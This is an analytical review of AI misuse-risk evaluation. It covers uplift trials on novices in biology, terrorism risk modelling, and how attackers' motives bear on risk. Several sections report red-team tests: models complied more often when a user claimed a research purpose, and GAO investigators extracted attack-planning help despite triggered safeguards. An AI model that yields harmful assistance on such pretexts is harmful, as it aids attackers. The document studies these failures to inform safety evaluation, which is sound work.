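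Zhang brings motives back in his examples, which are a graduate microbiologist with access to a university laboratory, whom he describes as ideologically committed, and a criminal group of five people who want money. He gives the group a short time horizon because its members want a quick payoff. If they wanted revenge on a particular company, they might keep going for a year. Zhang has used their motive to choose a tier, but another evaluator who saw only the finished profile would not know that.

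### Distance from harm

The CSIS post on ladders and gates describes attackers less formally, by their distance to harm, meaning what they still lack to cause it after the model has helped them. For example, a model can write propaganda for anyone, but a person with no audience remains far from influencing an election. In the post's metaphor, the model's help adds rungs to the attacker's ladder, and the height of the gate represents how hard the harmful outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be.

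The post lists six things to measure: the harmful outcome, the actor's existing resources, the bottleneck that the model weakens, the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, the obstacles that remain, and any benefit to defenders. It recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. This would show much about who could cause a harm, but the list omits intent. Ranking actors by how close they are to being able to cause harm would put a state with a large weapons laboratory and no wish to use it above an angry amateur who is trying hard to do so.

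CSIS compares its approach to the marginal-risk approach in NIST's guidance on misuse. Unlike the CSIS list, the NIST draft covers willingness to do harm, but it gives no numbers for it. A developer following the draft has to get them elsewhere, for instance from risk models that multiply the number of willing attackers by their chance of success.

### The lone novice

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that developers and their advisers worry too much about the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Hersman formerly ran the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson works on biotechnology at a British think tank. They think terrorist groups and states get too little scrutiny as a result, as do chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. Such attacks could still kill many people. Hersman and Nelson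 add that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one, though they give no example.

Developers have reasons for concentrating on novices and pandemics. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It also requires a risk to be "net new", meaning that the actor could not have caused the harm at that scale and cost with the tools of 2021. A model could make the most difference to a novice who wants to start an epidemic, because the novice generally can't do so alone, while a gunman or a state with an established weapons programme can often carry out its plans without a model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI feared its next models would soon provide such "novice uplift", which researchers have since measured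 in trials with novices. Google DeepMind's framework similarly expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most help with CBRN weapons.

These are reasonable grounds for deciding where a model adds the most ability, but they don't show that novices are the people most likely to use it. A group that already has money, members and a plan may gain less from a model than a novice would, but still be far more likely to attack.

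The objection applies more to the tests than to the frameworks. Zhang's survey includes Anthropic's "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and Meta's well-resourced groups, and OpenAI's "Critical" level concerns experts, so the frameworks describe more than the lone novice. But Hersman and Nelson point out that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. OpenAI plans safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and it uses their results as indicators for both. Hersman and Nelson reply that making a chemical weapon takes entirely different technical steps, so a test on viruses is a poor substitute. Developers could fix this by adding chemical and explosives tests, without learning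 anything about motives.

It is harder to decide which groups and states to add. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a sceptical reply to Hersman and Nelson, Al Mauroni complains that nobody will name a state or terrorist group with both the capability and the intent to make such weapons with AI. He asks why a disturbed loner wouldn't just buy a rifle, and why a state with a biological weapons programme would need a novel agent when older ones would do. A related argument in Breaking Defense (2026) is that terrorists are more likely to use AI to improve attacks with guns and explosives, with which they already kill thousands of people a year. If so, OpenAI's "net new" rule could exclude the most common form of misuse, because attackers could already carry out such attacks before the model existed.

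Heath wants regular red-teaming on terrorism and a dedicated channel for sharing intelligence about how terrorists use AI. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have tested some of their models on extremism, but neither defines the term in the reports he examined. He also acknowledges that some scholars of terrorism think the threat from AI is overstated.

Hersman and Nelson likewise want governments to share intelligence with developers, who lack classified information about states and armed groups. Governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. An article in War on the Rocks calls for permanent structures for such exchanges. Mauroni doubts that these partnerships will ever happen, and would rather have intelligence agencies find the people behind the threats and act against them. But if any group does have the intent he asks about, the evidence may well be in the classified files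 that Hersman and Nelson want developers to see.

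## Experiments on what models provide

The main published uplift trials study novices, the group of most concern in safety frameworks. Their results range from no detectable gain to more than a fourfold gain, and much of the difference seems to come from the kind of task.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices on physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use only the internet. They graded the results without knowing which group each person was in.

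From June to August 2025, participants came to a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with was harmless. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial measured what the models themselves could provide.

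The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with language models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

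Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore doesn't rule out that models help.

People with models did do better at several earlier points. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. By pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the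 main comparison.

### Answers on a screen

Novices gained far more from models when they could do the whole task at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a separate project from Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors. They gave eight sets of problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some were multiple-choice questions about virology and laboratory methods, and others were long programming tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

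The researchers also had scores from human experts for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The experts could not use models and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Vaccaro's team wanted trials to include this comparison, which suggests that many participants would have scored higher by submitting a model's answer unchanged.

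The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 is a ratio of odds, so the ratio of success rates is smaller and depends on the internet group's rate. If 20% of that group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which is a 54% chance, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate. If the internet group's rate had been 2%, the same odds ratio would give about 9%, which is more than four times as high.

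### Why the answers differ

The age of the models explains little of the difference in results between the laboratory and computer-based trials. Participants in both used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The laboratory group could also use GPT-5 for the last two weeks, so its models were, if anything, slightly newer. The UK AI Security Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025.

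The models' age may matter more when comparing these trials with older ones. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, summarise two older trials that also used written tasks. RAND, an American research institute, gave some of its 15 teams models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in quality between their attack plans and those of the other teams. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild gain. By 2025 novices were getting a fourfold gain on written problems, though these differed from the problems in the older trials.

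A model can complete a written task by producing the answer, but participants in the laboratory still had to do the work by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

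Novices also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but they asked for the correct ones about equally often. The models helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the participants could do anyway, and made no clear difference to the later tasks that stopped nearly everyone. An evaluator who had tested only cell growing would have expected many more people to finish.

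CSIS compares the protocol result with the laboratory trial and concludes that the protocol result is evidence about writing, not production. The laboratory trial also covered only part of the work, because Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a working laboratory. An attacker would have to obtain both, and the trial did not test whether a model would help with that. Developers have also released stronger models since 2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

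### How much uplift counts

Vaccaro and colleagues want measuring harmful uplift to become a standard part of safety testing. They say companies now measure it with different tasks and criteria, often with too few people or no control group, so the results can't be compared. They propose that government AI safety institutes register and review each trial's design before it starts. They also want evidence that a safe stand-in task predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone applies its results to a dangerous one. They suggest that the stand-in should explain more than a quarter of the variation in new results. This is a fairly low threshold, since nearly three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

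Researchers normally guard most carefully against false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues give priority to avoiding missed dangers, which could be much worse here. They want each trial to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain that would matter, such as a fivefold one. If a trial finds no significant difference, they say the evaluator should still have to show that any gain is below a limit chosen in advance. The laboratory trial's main result would pass this test with a fivefold limit but not a twofold one, because the upper end of its confidence interval is 2.62.

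Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, used a stricter standard for declaring uplift. They recruited 527 people, most with a little relevant education, to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Covering all four partly answers Hersman and Nelson's complaint about companies that test only for pandemics. Some participants used a model from the start. Others planned without one, and some of them used one to revise their plans the next day. Experts rated the plans, which nobody carried out, without knowing who had used a model.

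To count as "material" uplift, an improvement had to be at least 10% of the rating scale and statistically significant for both new and revised plans, after correction for the number of comparisons. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer provided material uplift when they retested it.

In at least one of the four fields, the model significantly improved one kind of plan and significantly worsened the other. Under this rule, a model that greatly improved first drafts but not revisions would not count as giving material uplift, even though an attacker might need only a first draft. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks, and recommend that evaluators also report the uncorrected results.

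### Volunteers and attackers

Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful uplift as the advantage that a determined user gains, but the people in these trials had no particular reason to be determined. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for doing well. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol, and participants could leave without penalty. Of their 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions. Thirteen of those 25 had access to models and 12 did not, so the losses probably didn't distort the comparison, but someone intent on an attack might have stayed.

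It is tempting to conclude that attackers would gain more from a model than volunteers do. More effort should make an attacker more likely to succeed, but uplift compares success with a model to success without one, and effort can raise both. Suppose that each try has a chance s of success, whatever happened on earlier tries. Then

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − s)^n.

One person might succeed on 5% of tries alone and 10% with a model, so without it he is slow but will probably succeed eventually. Another might never succeed alone, because he is missing something he can't work out, but succeed on 5% of tries with a model.

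| Tries | First person alone | First person with a model | Ratio | Second person alone | Second person with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 1.6 | 0% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99% | 1.1 | 0% | 92% |

If most attackers are like the first person, a trial of volunteers who give up early will overstate the uplift ratio for people who keep going. If most are like the second, it will understate the difference the model makes. More than half of the laboratory participants without models grew cells, and those with models mostly did so faster, which resembles the first case. But hardly anyone in either group finished all the core tasks, and eight weeks is too short to tell whether the rest would have finished with more time. Participants were also not allowed to study outside the sessions, which a determined attacker would surely do.

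Low effort by participants could have inflated the fourfold gain on written problems, because a bored participant can paste in a model's good answer but would have to work to find one with a search engine. But the models did better alone than when novices used them, so more motivated participants might have benefited more from them.

Attackers may also be more secretive than volunteers. Someone who doesn't dare ask a teacher or colleague has fewer alternatives to a model, and so may gain more from it. The laboratory trial already resembles this situation, because Hong and colleagues blocked email, chat and posting on forums for both groups. It probably overstates the gain for a group that includes a biologist. But a secretive person who thinks the company keeps his questions may ask very few, or ask so vaguely that the answers are of little use. He would then gain less than a volunteer with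 nothing to hide.

Fear would usually reduce an attacker's chance of success. The laboratory volunteers had safety training and no reason to fear the police. A man working in his garage might fear poisoning himself or being arrested, and he may rush the work or abandon it as a result. If he would abandon it with or without a model, a trial of calm volunteers overstates how much the model adds. But a model might also calm him. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse, argues that a model can remove a person's hesitation or make him feel that somebody takes his project seriously. A trial whose volunteers have no hesitation would miss this effect.

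Some attackers are less stable than the volunteers, who on average attended 37 of the 39 sessions. A person who sleeps badly and is convinced of things that aren't true may be worse at spotting a model's mistakes, and so gain less from it. But someone who can't organise his own work may gain more from using a model as a patient tutor. It is therefore unclear whether results from the volunteers overstate or understate how much a model would help these attackers.

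None of these trials measured how such differences affect uplift. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped those who used it most, or more motivated people may have both asked more questions and worked harder. Hong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the cell-growing task, but heavier users did not do significantly better.

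Gupta and colleagues came closest to including a motive. Each participant received about a page on an imaginary attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, and planned the attack as that person. For three of the four kinds of weapon, the attacker was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men bitter about having no sexual partner. He worked alone and had $7,500. The researchers judged that his ideology did not fit the pursuit of nuclear weapons, so they made the nuclear attacker a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000.

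They therefore used motives to match attackers to weapons, but did not test how motives affect uplift. Within each scenario, people with and without the model played the same attacker. Comparing the incel with the smuggler wouldn't isolate the effect of motive either, because the weapon, the task and the budget also differ.

A trial could test whether motive changes how much a model helps by having half the participants play an attacker who wants revenge and the other half one who wants money, and giving a model to some people in each half. Researchers could vary effort in the same way, by offering only some participants a large bonus for success. Even then, a student playing a bitter attacker would only be pretending, and only for six hours. Gupta and colleagues also chose the weapon and the target for their participants, which are probably the decisions a real attacker's motive would influence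 most.

### Changing the stated purpose

Some tests vary the reason a user gives for a request. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorist activity online, ran such a test on 27 models in 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the team graded nearly 2,500 responses, while the German broadcaster DW puts the number of requests at more than 2,300. The team sent each request to each model once. It wrote every request in three versions. One stated a harmful purpose, one gave no specific purpose, and one said that the user was a researcher.

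Models' compliance rate rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from harm to research and the technical content stayed the same. Over the whole test, models fully refused 57% of requests, and in another 15% they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would find.

These averages include two models with their safeguards deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, these two account for about seven percentage points of the average compliance rate, so the other models complied somewhat less often than the averages suggest. Models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of requests in some other areas, such as operational security.

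Tech Against Terrorism calls the useful part of an answer "uplift", but it only compared each answer with what a web search would find. No human users took part, so, as with red-teaming, the comparison does not show whether a reader could have used the extra information. The laboratory trial suggests that many novices could not.

Only the stated purpose changed between versions, so the test is good evidence that it affects models' responses. But a stated purpose is not the same as a motive, and the 42% rate applies to anyone who claims to be a researcher, honestly or not.

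To know how often models would help attackers, one would have to know what attackers say. If a share h of their requests openly state a harmful purpose and the rest claim to be research, then

share of attackers' requests that succeed = h × 17% + (1 − h) × 42%.

The answer is about 30% if half of the attackers are open about what they want, and about 40% if only one in ten is. Some attackers will be too angry or careless to hide what they want, while others will lie from the start. Testing models cannot reveal the proportions, but records of actual misuse may give some idea.

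*Guardrails Under Test* describes all its figures as lower bounds, because real users can ask again after a refusal. This is reasonable for what a persistent user could get from these models, but the figures are not lower bounds on harm, which also depends on whether attackers make these requests.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested safeguards on a smaller scale and released its findings as *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT that spring, randomly assigning two to a plan for mass casualties and two to a plan for an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four were triggered at some point, for example producing refusals, but the investigators got usable information from each within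 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans themselves, using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers. The headline of FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* instead attributes the plans mostly to the chatbots. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details came from which source. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one proposed date in the plans did not match any scheduled event, and some maps were inaccurate.

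Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It also accepted that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the chatbots. The test shows that experienced investigators could get past the safeguards of spring 2026, but it does not estimate uplift. The finding about safeguards may date quickly, because OpenAI says its newer model GPT-6 Astra generally refused more when the company replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses. Nobody outside the company has verified this.

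FedScoop quotes GAO's conclusion that the harm could have been grave "had we been malicious actors" and carried out the plans. The investigators asked the questions because a senator had requested the investigation, and their results could not show how many people would ask for other reasons.

### Who would try

The uplift trials have the same limit, although they are much better experiments. Hong and colleagues assigned models at random, so a reliable difference between their groups would have been caused by the models rather than by differences in who chose to use them. But it would have shown how the models affect people's performance on a task they had agreed to do, not how many people would start it unasked. Numerical risk models need another source for the number of people who would make an attempt.

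To measure attempted attacks by experiment, researchers would have to give a model to a random half of a population that includes people who want to hurt others, then count the attempts in each half. No ethics board would approve this. The experiment also might not work for rare attacks, because a whole country could go years without an attempt. To estimate the attempt rate, researchers therefore have to study attackers in other ways, including by examining how they choose among the attacks open to them.

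## How threat analysts model attackers' goals and choices

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of terrorists using them. Experts estimated how often terrorists would attack, what kind of target they would pick and which agent they would use. Most evaluators of language models ask less than this about attackers. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the model at DHS's request and in 2008 recommended that nobody use it to make decisions until DHS had corrected it. One of the main objections in the council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as chance events.

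### Choices treated as chance

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree, a branching diagram of the steps in an attack with a probability on every branch. Engineers use the same technique to study reactor accidents. The National Research Council describes a tree of 17 stages. At some stages the terrorists make a decision, and at others the authorities have a chance to detect or stop them. The first three stages covered four possible attack frequencies, eight kinds of target and 28 agents, which alone gave 4 × 8 × 28 = 896 branches. DHS calculated the risk of each path by multiplying the probabilities along it by the deaths expected at the end.

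This is a sensible way to study a reactor, where a valve's failure isn't deliberate, but a terrorist can look at the defences and change his plan. If the government stockpiles a treatment for one agent, he may choose another, but the estimates stay the same until someone asks the experts again. The committee therefore wanted the analysis to produce the probability of each choice, instead of taking it from experts at the start. Analysts would enter what the terrorists know, want and can afford, and calculate which attack would serve them best. The committee recommended exploring such models in addition to event trees, so it was not asking DHS to give up probabilities.

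Five of its members illustrated the point in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) by imagining someone applying the DHS method before September 11. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as weapons, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is not quite fair to event trees, because any one detailed scenario is unlikely in advance and the method adds up the risks of all of them. A small figure for one path therefore isn't necessarily a mistake. A more serious problem is that the figures stay the same when the defences change.

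The committee also told DHS to drop the stage that estimated how often terrorists would attack, which it considered a distraction. The models it preferred can help predict which attack a terrorist will choose, but they don't estimate how many terrorists there are. DHS had also rescaled its results so that the 28 risks added up to 1, so readers could see how the risks ranked but couldn't work out the absolute level of risk.

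In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt the "credible, substantiated" recommendations. Parnell and colleagues write that nothing in DHS's 2008 update would have changed the committee's assessment.

### When the terms depend on each other

Several American methods for protecting infrastructure used a simpler formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Its terms correspond roughly to the attempt rate, the chance of success and the harm per success. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods based on it can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. One reason is that the terms may be correlated, a point Brown and Cox (2011) restate in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. The formula ignores these correlations, which can reverse its rankings.

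Suppose two warehouses each have a 10% chance of an attempted burglary this year. At the first, the alarm is off one night in ten, and burglars always succeed when it is off and never when it is on, so the average vulnerability is 10%. At the second, any attempt has a 20% chance of success. If the goods are worth the same, the formula gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the first and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the second, so the second looks twice as risky. But if burglars check the alarm and come only when it is off, every attempt on the first warehouse succeeds, and its true risk is 0.1, five times that of the second.

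The formula would hold if vulnerability were defined strictly as the chance of success on the nights when burglars actually come, but to work that out, the owner has to know how burglars choose their night. Brown and Cox make this point in a longer article from the same year, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, using the example of an attacker who waits until his chance of success reaches a level he finds acceptable. A more patient attacker strikes less often but is more likely to succeed when he does. In an uplift trial, by contrast, the researchers decide when the volunteers start.

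Attackers may also read the defender's analysis. One who sees a ranking of likely attacks may avoid those at the top because he expects the defender to have prepared for them, which makes the ranking wrong. Another may trust the defender's judgment and attempt whatever the defender thinks is most likely to succeed. A published misuse evaluation could conceivably have either effect.

In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, so he picks B. But suppose he can find out beforehand whether each would work, and he picks A if both would. He then attempts A 30% of the time and B 42% of the time, and gives up the other 28%. Brown and Cox consider this the lowest risk for the defender, because he is no longer certain to attack. However, the chance of a successful attack has risen from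 60% to 72%, because he no longer wastes his effort on plans that would fail. A language model that helped people check their plans could likewise lead to fewer attempts and more successes.

Cox instead preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes his conclusion that such models appear to be practical. To use one, the defender has to know what counts as "best" for the attacker.

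### From objectives to choices

Most formal models of attackers start from a simple rule. The attacker compares his options and picks the one that is worth most to him:

choose the option a with the highest EU(a) = p(a) × v(a) − c(a).

EU stands for expected utility, p(a) is the chance of success as the attacker sees it, v(a) is how much he values success, and c(a) represents the money, effort and danger the attempt involves. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so he attacks only if some attack has an expected utility above 0. A capability evaluation helps estimate p, and also c if the evaluators record how long the work takes. To estimate v, analysts have to study what attackers want.

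Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010), in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, analysed al-Qaeda's objectives. They had no direct contact with the organisation and relied on what its members and spiritual leaders had written and said, mostly between 1998 and 2008, according to *Listening in on terrorist plans*. In this kind of work, the analyst collects statements of what the group wants, restates each as an objective, and asks why the group cares about it. If the objective matters because it helps to achieve something else, it is a means; otherwise it is an end. For instance, raising money is usually a means, while driving out a foreign army may be an end. The analyst then arranges the objectives in a hierarchy, with the broadest at the top.

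Von Winterfeldt and other colleagues later applied the method to the Islamic State and Hezbollah. For *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State*, they analysed interviews and presentations by 59 experts as well as leaders' speeches. They listed the objectives of leaders and followers separately, which is useful because a follower may join for reasons the leaders don't share. *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* covers all three groups and notes that terrorists' objectives are less well understood than their capabilities.

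A list of objectives doesn't yet predict a choice. The analyst also has to judge how well each attack would serve each objective, and how much each objective matters:

v(a) = w₁ × s₁(a) + w₂ × s₂(a) + … + wₙ × sₙ(a).

Each s is an attack's score on one objective, and each w is the weight of that objective. The weights add up to 1.

In 2009 Heather Rosoff and Richard John proposed getting these numbers from an expert who stands in for the attacker. *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries* (John and Rosoff, 2014) describes the procedure. The expert lists the attacks the group might consider, the things outside its control that could affect those attacks, and the group's objectives. She then creates a scale for each objective, scores every attack on each one, and weights the objectives as she thinks the group would. She also judges the group's attitude to risk, for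 example whether it would prefer a certain small success to an even chance of a large one.

The expert will be unsure of many of these numbers. Analysts can therefore give a range for each, draw values at random many times, and count how often each attack comes out best. This gives

P(a) = the probability that EU(a) is higher than the EU of every other option.

DHS helped fund this kind of work through CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California. One project there aimed to turn models of terrorists' preferences into probabilities of their choices, the kind the committee had asked for.

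*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines statistical risk analysis with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide. Ordinary game theory usually assumes that players know each other's values and know that the others know theirs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009), a set of slides for a workshop that year, calls this assumption unrealistic.

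*Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for advising only one side in a conflict. The analyst first writes down her beliefs about the opponent's values, capabilities, probability estimates and way of reasoning. She then solves the decision problem from his point of view, which gives her a probability for each thing he might do. The defender can use these probabilities to compare possible defences. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) also allows for opponents who reason in different ways or act at random.

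### When better odds change nothing

Suppose a group can carry out a conventional attack that has a 50% chance of success. It values success at 10 and the attempt itself at −1, so the attack is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The group could also try a new method, valuing success at 40 and the attempt at −5. If the new method's chance of success is p, trying it is worth 40p − 5. These values measure what the group wants and need not correspond to deaths or damage.

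At first p is 0.05, so the new method is worth −3. A language model then raises p to 0.15. The group's capability has tripled, but the new method is still worth only 1, so the group carries on with its conventional attack, which is worth 4. It switches only if 40p − 5 exceeds 4, so p must exceed 0.225. A much smaller improvement, from 0.20 to 0.25, would change the group's choice, though a trial might easily fail to detect that improvement.

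Another group has the same skills and the same conventional attack, but values success with the new method at 15 because its supporters would be horrified. It switches only if 15p − 5 is greater than 4, so p must exceed 0.6. The two groups could get identical results in an uplift trial. A person with no conventional attack available would instead compare the new method with doing nothing.

| Best alternative | Value of success with the new method | Chooses the new method if p exceeds |
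|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack, worth 4 | 40 | 22.5% |
| Conventional attack, worth 4 | 15 | 60% |
| Doing nothing, worth 0 | 40 | 12.5% |
| Doing nothing, worth 0 | 15 | 33.3% |

So the rise from 5% to 15%, which makes no difference to either group, would lead someone in the third row to attack when they otherwise wouldn't. This is what people fear about the lone novice.

A model could also change the first group's choice by saving it work. If the work required fell from 5 to 1 while p stayed at 0.15, the new method would be worth 40 × 0.15 − 1 = 5, and the group would switch. Because p is the attackers' own estimate of their chance of success, a group that wrongly thought a chatbot had raised its chance to 30% would also switch, and would probably fail.

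An analyst who doesn't know which group she faces can use adversarial risk analysis. Suppose she thinks values of 40 and 15 are equally likely, and that the group has the conventional attack available either way. At p = 0.15 she predicts no switch. At p = 0.3 only a group with the higher value would switch, so she puts the chance at 50%, and above p = 0.6 she puts it at 100%. This is one way to estimate the share of attackers who would use a model, which was assumed in the example of 100 attackers. But if she had given the higher value only a 10% chance, her forecast at p = 0.3 would have been 10%. She couldn't learn which of these starting beliefs was better by testing the language model more carefully.

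### Intelligence about particular groups

Intelligence-led assessment is a less mathematical way to learn what attackers want. Analysts begin with evidence about a particular group, such as its communications, its past operations and the people it recruits, and judge what it is trying to do and how it works. (Judging whether one named person is about to turn violent is a separate practice.)

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has published a commentary that recommends this approach for AI. The commentary reports July 2024 research by CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, on malicious code, radicalisation and attack planning. The CETaS researchers wanted evaluators to consider malicious actors' preferences, readiness to adopt new technology and group dynamics, as well as the wider conditions in which they operate. They still valued capability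 tests and proposed intelligence-led assessment to complement them. According to the commentary, 85.6% of generative AI evaluations concern what the model can do, 5.3% how people interact with it, and 9.1% its effects on society.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* made a similar complaint much earlier, in 2008. It observed that bioterrorism risk assessments had emphasised vulnerabilities, consequences and technology, and usually gave little or no consideration to existing knowledge about actual adversaries.

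The proposal makes sense under the choice rule. Evaluators can estimate how much a model raises p, while intelligence analysts may know what else the group could do, what it wants and whether its members trust anything online. If the group has skilled bomb-makers and its leader has banned chatbots, even a large uplift may make no difference. But the combined forecast can only be as good as the intelligence, and there may be none on a newly formed group.

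### How well stand-ins predict

John and Rosoff tested the expert method on two animal-rights groups that use civil disobedience. For each group, a research assistant built a model of its preferences from its website and publications, without contacting anyone in the group. John and Rosoff then compared the model with the answers of someone who belonged to the group or worked for it. They had found no earlier published research on whether this kind of model was valid.

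In the first study, the assistant and the insider each drew up their own list of possible campaigns. Only four campaigns appeared on both lists, and the two sets of values for these had a correlation of 0.81. That is not statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a correlation above 0.95 when there are only four items. In the second study, the correlation was 0.58 across seven campaigns. Some of that agreement was built in, because the insider had received the assistant's list of campaigns, objectives and scores and supplied only his own weights and attitude to risk. Both models ranked the same campaign first, but there was little agreement about the other six.

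The assistant and the insiders disagreed most about media attention. In the first study, the assistant gave it 18% of the total weight and the insider gave it 41%. The second insider also gave it much more weight than the assistant had. Both insiders insisted that attention was an end in itself, although their groups' publications focused on animals.

A gap of this size can change a prediction. For example, one campaign might score 90 out of 100 for attention and 20 for everything else, while another scores 30 and 60. With the assistant's weight, the first is worth 0.18 × 90 + 0.82 × 20 = 32.6 and the second is worth 54.6. With the insider's weight, they are worth 48.7 and 47.7, which puts the first slightly ahead. A similar mistake about terrorists could lead analysts to underestimate their interest in AI, since a strange new weapon may get more coverage than a bomb even if it kills fewer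 people.

These were also fairly easy cases. The groups published a lot about themselves and didn't try to hide their activities, and John and Rosoff could find somebody to ask. They compared the assistants' models with what an insider said he preferred, not with what the group later did. Their studies are some evidence that an outsider can work out roughly what a group wants, but they aren't evidence that the method predicts attacks.

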